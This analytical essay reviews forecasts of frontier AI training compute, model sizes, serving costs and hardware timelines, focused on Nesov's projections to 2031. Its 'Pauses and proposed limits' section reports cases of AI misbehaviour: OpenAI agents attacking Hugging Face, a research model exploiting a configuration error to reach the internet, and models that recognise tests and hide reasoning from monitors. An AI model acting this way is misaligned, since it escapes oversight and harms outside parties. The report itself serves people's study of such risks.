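OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOPs of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

Pretraining at GPT-4.5's scale still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1B to 405B parameters, to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have improved. Meta released the eight models within eight months, so training methods had little time to improve between them. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted.

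It was a poor product, though. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Meanwhile, developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until 2024 they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the stages that follow it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new methods for training reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could spend $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited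 data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, with Anthropic already ahead in coding. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of well-made problems and many experiments, which take longer and cost more with a larger model. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

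Figures from December 2026 support this account. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer compares pretraining loss with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
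|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5's extra pretraining raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o, while reinforcement learning raised it by 22 points in o3 with almost no change in loss. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with the same reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how much the two methods would have achieved together.

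Epoch AI expected the preference for smaller training runs to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but only while it was a small part of total training compute. Once post-training costs as much as pretraining, tripling its compute again is a major expense. Epoch AI therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of pretraining data or of problems for reinforcement learning.

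### The return to pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's base models, meaning its models before reinforcement learning, have improved quickly since early 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published their log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, on a set of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, differ little on this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

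*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but the data are much weaker evidence that the models have grown. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-4.5 lowered it by only about 0.034 with ten times the compute and two years of better methods. OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76, which is 0.144 below GPT-4o. At GPT-4.5's rate of improvement, a drop that large from compute alone would take more than 10,000 times the compute, which no developer has had. Better data, architecture or training methods must account for most of the drop, unless the measurement is misleading. It could be, because OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

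OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's size or training compute, so outsiders can't check Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, was more specific. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOPs, and many far less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. He said this included models that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The 0.3 GW cluster that Nesov assumes for 2026 could supply 1e26 FLOPs in about a week.

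Nesov replied that "most" allows exceptions. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 probably used more, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. His estimate for Mythos 5 could still be right, but Anthropic evidently doesn't train every leading model with the largest run it can manage.

Larger runs may be under way. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis told clients that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model called Doug, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. An X user who follows OpenAI's plans called it the company's largest pretraining run so far and expected a release by November. OpenAI's loss chart includes an unreleased November model, but nobody has confirmed that it is Doug. Anthropic's chart also includes an unreleased November model, whose loss is much lower than its predecessors'.

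### What a larger model would cost its users

Extra total parameters improve a model and add little to its cost per token until the model is too large for its hardware, so the cost of a larger model depends mainly on its active parameters.

The price of input matters most to a developer with large customers. Nesov notes that 98% of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were input. The cost of output should rise less than the cost of input, because caches grow more slowly than the model.

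Nesov estimates the price of his 2028 model from that of Mythos 5, which he lists at $10 per million input tokens. The new model's 7.9T active parameters are about six times the 1.3T he assumes for Mythos 5, so each token takes six times the arithmetic. A Rubin die does 3.5 times as many FP4 operations per second as a GB200 die. A Rubin rack draws 225 kW instead of 140 kW, and Nesov guesses that a gigawatt of datacenter will cost 20% more per year, so each die costs about 1.9 times as much to run. Arithmetic therefore becomes 3.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.8 times cheaper, and

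$10 × 6 / 1.8 ≈ $33

Output would cost $165 at his five-to-one ratio. The calculation assumes that Kyber racks cost no more per die than Oberon racks and that Anthropic keeps the same percentage margin.

Nesov puts that margin at 70% or more, so Mythos 5 would cost Anthropic at most $3 per million input tokens and the 2028 model at most $10. Anthropic could charge $20 for the 2028 model and keep half. He bases the margin on Opus 4.6, which sells for $5, and assumes that Mythos 5 has at most twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.6.

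The December disclosure makes this assumption doubtful. If Opus 4.6 used less than 1e26 FLOPs, as Nesov now thinks likely, his size formula gives it at most about 370B active parameters. Mythos 5, at 1.3T, would then be at least 3.5 times as large but only twice the price. If Anthropic's margin on Opus 4.6 is 70% and both models run on the same hardware, its margin on Mythos 5 would be less than 50%. The $33 estimate for the 2028 model would not change, but Anthropic would have less room to charge below it.

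Mythos 5 could also be smaller than Nesov thinks. If it is twice the upper limit for Opus 4.6, it has about 750B active parameters, and the 2028 model would be a bigger step up in cost. The table shows the results of his method for this case, for the less sparse 2028 model that a developer might train if Kyber racks are late, and for his 2029 model.

| Model | Active parameters compared with Mythos 5 | Price per million input tokens |
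|---|---|---|
| 2028, 7.9T active | 6x | $33 |
| 2028, 9.4T active, for Rubin racks | 7x | $40 |
| 2028, 7.9T active, if Mythos 5 has 750B | 11x | $59 |
| 2029, 22T active, on Rubin | 17x | $94 |
| 2029, 22T active, on Feynman | 17x | $76 |

The 22T model would cost about as much as GPT-4.5 did, or more. GPT-4.5 failed at that price in 2025, when much cheaper models were better at coding. Some buyers will pay more for a better model, since Mythos 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.6 and Anthropic continued the line with version 5.2 in November 2026. But their willingness to pay double is little evidence that they would pay seven to nine times as much, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of its revenue comes from Mythos.

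A developer could also use a very large model mainly to produce training data for smaller ones, or train the smaller ones to imitate it. The developer could then serve the large model to few customers or none, so its list price would matter less.

### Long runs and slow feedback

A long run commits a developer to choices about architecture and data that may soon be out of date. The base model of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for example, roughly matches that of a predecessor three times its size. A commenter on LessWrong gave the earlier example of Alibaba's Qwen-Next, which has 3B active parameters and came close to an older Qwen model with 22B. In the time one run of 1.3e27 FLOPs takes, a developer could instead train 13 models at 1e26 FLOPs each on the same cluster and apply what it learned from each to the next.

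A long run also takes chips from research. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The largest runs also bring engineering problems. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster had, so the team had to change its training software to use several.

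Small experiments are still useful to developers of large models because they show which methods to use in the large run. But a bad choice costs more in a longer run, which gives developers a reason to wait until a new method is proven.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter to generate each token and about six more to learn from it. Doubling the active parameters therefore halves the number of tokens the model can generate and learn from with the same compute. A very small model can generate many more tokens but may be unable to learn from them. There should be a best size in between, as there is in pretraining.

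Researchers know little about the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong knew of no paper on the question, and thought the best split could be ten times as many FLOPs for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or forty times as many for pretraining as for reinforcement learning. Equal time on the chips would give pretraining about four times as many FLOPs, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Research papers at that time dealt mostly with keeping reinforcement learning stable at larger scales.

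Nesov's compute figures cover only pretraining and leave reinforcement learning to a company's other chips. If it took part of the same budget, the model would shrink. With data scarce, model size grows with the 3/4 power of pretraining compute, so his forecasts become:

| Share of the budget for reinforcement learning | Active parameters, 2029 | Active parameters, 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22T | 48T |
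| Half | 13T | 28T |
| 90% | 4T | 8.5T |

Splitting compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning would delay a model with 20T or more active parameters from 2029 to 2031. If reinforcement learning takes 90%, the forecast stays below 10T throughout. The table varies only the pretraining budget. If the best model size is smaller for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, developers would have reason to choose even fewer active parameters.

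Recent results suggest that both pretraining and the training that follows it improve models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores rise from 130 to 140, according to IT之家. Pachocki, however, describes reinforcement learning and similar methods as mostly harnessing what pretraining produces. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but it began to get groundbreaking answers only with the base model that had a loss of about 0.76. Reinforcement learning also improved over that period, so the lower loss may not be the only cause.

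### Pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the first pause followed an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra could be dangerous in cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in frontier training in general. Axios reported more narrowly that OpenAI had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

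The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Pretraining involves no tools, so this wording may not have covered it. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, the company "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not mention pretraining, which may have continued throughout.

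Anthropic's delay did affect pretraining. On 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date, but notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has not said how large the model will be. If available compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so a later start could allow a slightly larger run.

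Pachocki has called for broader restraint. On 6 September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November he proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. They would not exceed each limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

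Such a limit would apply directly to pretraining and remove much of the reason to train the largest possible model. As methods improved, a developer could reach the permitted loss with less compute and spend the rest on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this a weakness of the proposal. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model, and heavier use of reinforcement learning could teach models to pursue high scores in unintended ways. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one.

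Kaplan also gives mixed evidence on whether larger models are riskier. Anthropic's larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and those with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

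As of early December 2026, the loss limit was still a proposal. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 and that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of.

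## How the forecast dates have been revised

Nesov has been publishing forecasts about very large training runs since at least December 2024. The early forecasts are about compute, those of late 2025 are mostly about which hardware could serve a model, and the June 2026 series gives active and total parameters for each year. Over that time, his date for serving 30T total parameters on Nvidia hardware moved from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, while his date for 10T active parameters moved later, from 2028 to some point between 2028 and 2029.

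The table lists the forecasts in the order he wrote them. Approximate dates come from the chips and models he mentions.

| Written | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Compute for one run | 5 GW systems ready by 2028, maybe late 2027 |
| 2025 | Growth of pretraining compute | About three times slower from 2027–2029 |
| 2025, after March | Compute for one run | At most 2e28 FLOPs in FP8 in late 2026 |
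| September 2025 or soon after | Active parameters a developer could train | 10T, on a 2 GW system built in 2027 |
| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Total parameters suited to Kyber racks | 80T in FP8 or 160T in FP4, in 2028 |
| About December 2025 | Total parameters served to all users | 30T in late 2028 or 2029 on Nvidia, from late 2026 on TPUs |
| March 2026 or soon after | Serving hardware | No eight-rack Nvidia system for 2027; Kyber buildout in 2028 |
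| June 2026 | Active and total parameters | A figure for each year to 2031 |
| Late September 2026 or after | Total parameters that are possible | 20T in 2026, 200T in 2028, 2,000T in 2032 |

### Compute forecasts of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Nesov argued in *What o3 Becomes by 2028* (2024) that such results made companies much more likely to pay for $150 billion training systems, each of which would draw about 5 GW and allow runs of 5e28 FLOPs.

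He gave no model size, but at the 60 tokens per parameter he then assumed for dense models, 5e28 FLOPs would train one with about 12T parameters, all of them active. He assumed 50T tokens of usable text and thought developers could repeat it 15 times if they accepted some loss of quality. His June 2026 forecast assumes four times as many unique tokens, not all of them text, and at most about four passes over them.

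Nesov's 2024 forecast was about a year too early, judging by his June 2026 series. In 2024 he expected 1 GW systems built in 2025 to produce models of 5e27 FLOPs in 2026. In the later series, the 2026 models are trained with 1.3e27 FLOPs on 0.3 GW, and the first 1 GW run is for a 2027 model. The 5 GW run is for a 2029 model, on chips installed by the end of 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, so construction was not the main problem. Nesov now assumes that a company put only 15% to 30% of its power into one run.

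In a post probably from 2025, Nesov predicted that growth in pretraining compute would slow about threefold in 2027–2029. The cost of a leading training system had been rising about sixfold every two years, and its compute about 14-fold. At that pace, a leading system would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, which he thought companies couldn't pay unless AI became a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 2.2-fold every two years, through cheaper hardware alone.

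The slowdown now comes at the end of that period. In the June 2026 series, compute rises 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 and 13-fold from 2027 to 2029, but less than threefold from 2029 to 2031. He had feared that spending might grow more slowly than it has, though he had named commercial success as the exception.

### How memory entered the forecasts

Google released no "Ultra" version of Gemini 2, and Nesov at first took this as a sign that Google had chosen to use less compute than it had available. He changed his mind in the second half of 2025. Google's newest TPUs then had only 8 TB of HBM per pod, which may have been too little to serve an Ultra model. He estimated that Ironwood would allow a premium Gemini 3 model with 8T to 12T total parameters, or perhaps 15T to 20T.

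Nesov was still making separate estimates of what developers could train. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, which *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes as a chip for prefill that favours arithmetic over memory bandwidth. Nesov calculated that it could also pretrain very large models. Multiplying two square matrices of width N takes arithmetic proportional to N³ but data movement proportional to N², so wider matrices need less bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic. By his figures, matrices must be at least 7,500 wide for CPX's memory to keep up with its arithmetic, and about 17,000 wide for the network to keep up. A model with 10T active parameters, 150 layers and eight active experts per layer would have matrices about 50,000 wide.

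He then assumed a 2 GW system of Rubin racks with CPX chips, built in 2027 and training in FP4 for four months at 30% utilisation. It would supply 8e28 FLOPs. At 120 tokens per active parameter,

active parameters = √(8e28 / 720) ≈ 10.5T

Nesov thought this model would be too large for Rubin racks to serve efficiently, but not for the Kyber racks due soon afterwards. He compared the model to GPT-4.5, which also came out before there were enough suitable racks. For a model that Rubin itself could serve, he suggested 5T active and 20T total parameters.

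His estimate of 80T to 160T total parameters used the same 8e28 FLOPs and about 10T active parameters. He allotted 80 TB of a Kyber rack's planned 150 TB of memory to the weights, which is enough for 80T parameters in FP8 or 160T in FP4. The run needed 1,200T tokens and he thought there might be 250T unique ones, but he expected developers to cope with the shortage without making the model larger. The equal split he adopted in 2026 would have raised the active parameters from 10T to more than 20T.

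Nesov's forecast from about December 2025 dealt with serving, though *AI in 2025* first misreported it as being about active parameters. Nesov expected OpenAI to catch up with Google and Anthropic during 2026, once it had enough GB200 and GB300 racks. Ironwood would then let Google and Anthropic serve models with tens of trillions of total parameters from the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, and OpenAI would fall behind again until Kyber racks arrived in late 2028 or 2029.

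He had also speculated that Nvidia might have an eight-rack scale-up system ready for 2027. On 24 March 2026, Patel and colleagues published a report on Nvidia's plans. He concluded from it that the system would be too expensive to ship in volume, and dropped the idea. That left the single Kyber rack as Nvidia's first large increase in memory per system, and he now put its full buildout in 2028, the early end of his previous range.

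### The June 2026 estimates

| Model of | Active parameters | Total parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3T | 10T | 8x |
| 2027 | 3.8T | 30T | 8x |
| 2028 | 7.9T | 240T | 30x |
| 2029 | 22T | 650T | 30x |
| 2030 | 26T | 790T | 30x |
| 2031 | 48T | 1,400T | 30x |

Nesov changed his view of Nvidia's racks but kept his earlier estimate of the 2027 model's size. In late 2025 he had already calculated that a cluster of 600,000 Ironwood chips would call for about 4T active parameters, and that 2027 models should have about 30T total parameters if the serving hardware allowed it.

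The June formula, which counts memory bandwidth as well as capacity, lets a 30T model run on Rubin racks, which came out a year before Kyber was due. The June series also shortens the assumed wait between a rack's release and its buildout to one year, although GB200 took about two. With a two-year wait, Rubin would be ready for a 30T flagship in 2028 instead of 2027.

Little evidence supports the shorter wait, since Rubin is only now being installed. The 2027 date does not depend on it, because GB200 racks could serve the model at somewhat below his target speed. For Google and Anthropic, the date did not move earlier, since he had expected them to reach this size around the end of 2026.

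The date for 10T active parameters moved because of three changes that partly cancel out. The June series gives the 2028 model 2e28 FLOPs instead of the 8e28 he had calculated in 2025. It raises the power from 2 to 3 GW but assumes Blackwell chips training in FP8, where the earlier estimate had Rubin chips training in FP4. The length of the run makes no difference, because three months at 40% utilisation is the same amount of work as four months at 30%. A quarter of the compute halves the active parameters. Going from 8x to 30x sparsity doubles the ratio of tokens to parameters, which cuts them by another 29%. The data shortage then makes the model 2.1 times as large:

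10.5T × 0.5 × 0.71 × 2.1 ≈ 7.9T

By the same rule, pretraining a model with 10T active parameters takes 2.7e28 FLOPs. Nesov forecasts that compute will grow fourfold from the 2028 model to the 2029 one, so developers would pass 10T about a quarter of the way between them. The forecast date has therefore slipped by only months since 2025.

It could disappear if developers trained in FP4 after all. Blackwell is rated to run twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so the same 3 GW would supply 4e28 FLOPs and the 2028 model would have about 13T active parameters. This is more plausible than it was in 2025 because NVIDIA has trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in 4 bits, though the speed-up measured on a small model was far below the rated one.

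### After the July report on Kyber

SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028. According to James in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028*, SemiAnalysis does not expect production-ready switches with built-in optical links before the Feynman generation. Until then, Nvidia has to connect Rubin Ultra chips with copper.

A commenter on Nesov's June forecast mentioned the delay and argued that OpenAI and others could not match the largest models of Google and Anthropic until Feynman was widely available. Nesov has not changed the June table, which has 240T total parameters in 2028 on Kyber racks. Pushing his Kyber date back a year would put the buildout in 2029, or in 2030 if it went at GB200's pace.

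Nesov's newest summary, from late September or later, keeps almost the same figure for 2028. By his very approximate estimate, 2T total parameters were possible in 2025 and 20T in 2026, and 200T will be possible in 2028 and 2,000T in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. Anthropic went from Sonnet to Opus to Fable in the first tenfold increase, and he thinks the next two could each bring similar progress.

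The estimates for the next year have gone up. He now thinks Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra probably have 10T to 20T total parameters each, while the June series estimated 10T for 2026. He thinks OpenAI's next model could have 40T to 60T if OpenAI designs it for Rubin, compared with the June series' estimate of 30T for 2027.

His forecast of a 200T model in 2028 is harder to reconcile with a delay to the Kyber rack. By his formula, a model of that size would run at about half his target speed on Rubin racks. A developer could accept that speed or use TPUs, but 2028 now looks too early for a company that depends on Nvidia and wants fast output.

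### What other forecasters predict

Other forecasters mostly predict compute or hardware. Nesov's rule for scarce data, with 30x sparsity and 200T unique tokens, gives a rough conversion from their compute figures to model sizes. The forecasters don't make these conversions themselves.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Active parameters by Nesov's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, June 2026 | Model size | 7.9T active in 2028, 22T in 2029 | 10T between 2028 and 2029 |
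| Epoch AI | Training compute | Growth of 5x a year | 10T around the end of 2027 |
| AI 2027 | Training compute | 1e28 FLOPs in late 2026 | About 5T in late 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis | Chips and racks | Kyber in 2028 | None |

Epoch AI's published trend describes measured growth in training compute, so extending it to 2028 is a further assumption. The date in the table comes from extending the trend from Grok 4 in mid-2025. That date is too early because it assumes all of the compute goes to pretraining. If only half does, the same trend reaches 10T active parameters in mid-2028, close to Nesov's date.

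Developers may train smaller models on more text to reduce serving costs, so compute forecasts don't translate directly into forecasts of model size. Epoch AI dates the shift to smaller models to early 2023, after ChatGPT had brought far more users than companies had planned for. A forecast made then that assumed models would keep growing with compute would have overestimated their size in 2024.

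AI 2027 had an early version of its fictional model Agent-2 trained with 1e28 FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic in late 2026, a figure that comes from a 2025 discussion between Nesov and one of the AI 2027 forecasters. Nesov thought this was the most that 2 GW of Blackwell chips could supply by then. He and the forecaster agreed that Rubin would be about twice as efficient as Blackwell and that developers would start using it around early 2027. Nesov's June estimate for the largest 2026 runs is about an eighth of the AI 2027 figure. No known run has come near 1e28 FLOPs, so that figure was probably too high for 2026.

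Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOPs would take at least 200,000 chips, which fits Nesov's figure of 1.3e27 FLOPs from 200,000 H100s. He also said that a pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 H100s. That would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". Nesov's later runs are less extreme, taking 25% to 33% of a company's power, but You's objection applies to them too.

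SemiAnalysis publishes the most detail on hardware, but its reports used here don't forecast model size by year. Its tests with DeepSeek R1 show how much cheaper Rubin could make serving. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues reported that early Rubin systems delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200. Such results help in estimating what developers can afford to serve, but not what they will choose to train.

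The chief scientist of an AI assistant start-up has also estimated the sizes of closed models by testing their recall of obscure facts, on the theory that a model can't compress isolated facts and so needs parameters to store them. The scores of 89 open models rose steadily with their parameter counts, and extrapolating that trend gave 9.7T for GPT-5.5. This is close to Nesov's 10T for the largest 2026 models. It is weak confirmation, though, because GPT-5.5's estimated size is well beyond that of the largest open model, and a company could improve a model's recall by training it longer on relevant text.

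A commenter on LessWrong objects that Nesov focuses too much on total parameters. The commenter argues that the coming increases will be in active parameters. Developers could already train models with many total and few active parameters, the commenter says, but reinforcement learning with many active parameters only becomes practical on the new racks and TPUs. Nesov's own series partly supports this for 2027, when active and total parameters both triple. In 2028, however, the active count only doubles, and most of the increase in total parameters comes from higher sparsity.

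### How well the forecasts have held up

Nesov's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. He expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and about 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for November is close to that, at 824 MW, which excludes power for cooling. If Astra is as large as he thinks, he was also right that Nvidia's customers would not have enough GB200 and GB300 racks for a larger flagship model until mid to late 2026.

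Nesov based one correct prediction on an inaccurate report. Bloomberg had reported that Abilene would have only 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. Nesov concluded that OpenAI would not have a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2025 and would use the name "GPT-5" for something else. OpenAI did use the name for something else, but the site was on course for about three times as much compute as Bloomberg's figure implied, even if each GB200 in the report meant a pair of chips.

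He has done worse at predicting what companies would do with their hardware. He overestimated the share of its power that a company would use for one training run in 2026. In late 2025 he thought OpenAI would probably soon release a version of GPT-4.5 with much more reinforcement learning, but in June 2026 he noted that it never had. He also thought xAI might serve a 6T Grok 5 from early 2026, but xAI had still not released Grok 5 in November. These mistakes matter for the later dates because the series assumes that developers will train the largest model their compute and data justify.

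The models' sizes are almost impossible to check. Nesov's figure of 10T to 20T for Fable 5 and Astra is an estimate, so it can't confirm his earlier forecast for 2026. Such estimates are uncertain. For example, he first judged from GPT-5.5's price that it was in the same class as Claude Opus 4.7, well below Mythos, but later allowed that it might have had as much pretraining compute as Mythos 5.

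Much of the evidence also depends on SemiAnalysis. Nesov relied on it for the world's AI power after 2027, each company's power at the end of 2026 and 2027, the speed of CPX racks and the fate of the eight-rack system. The chip count for GPT-4, his starting point in 2023, also matches leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed, according to Transformer. An error in SemiAnalysis's figures would affect the forecasts for several years. For instance, if the later power estimates are 30% too high, the models of 2029 to 2031 would have about 18% fewer active parameters than forecast.

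Some of these inputs have independent support, such as OpenAI's disclosed capacity, Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites and Anthropic's prospectus. The steps from compute to model size have less support, because Nesov chose the sparsity, the supply of data and the rule for scarce data himself. Commenters have questioned all three choices, but none of the other forecasters here has produced an alternative series of model sizes.

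Nesov gives his dates with words such as "likely" and "plausibly" rather than probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he considers a model with 20T active parameters in 2029 a little more likely than not or nearly certain. Epoch AI, by contrast, gives a 90% confidence interval for its compute trend. Nesov has written that it is useful to treat most ideas as exploratory engineering (working out what would be possible under stated assumptions) rather than forecasting. His revisions since 2024 have moved several dates by a year or more, so an error of that size in the June 2026 dates would be unsurprising.
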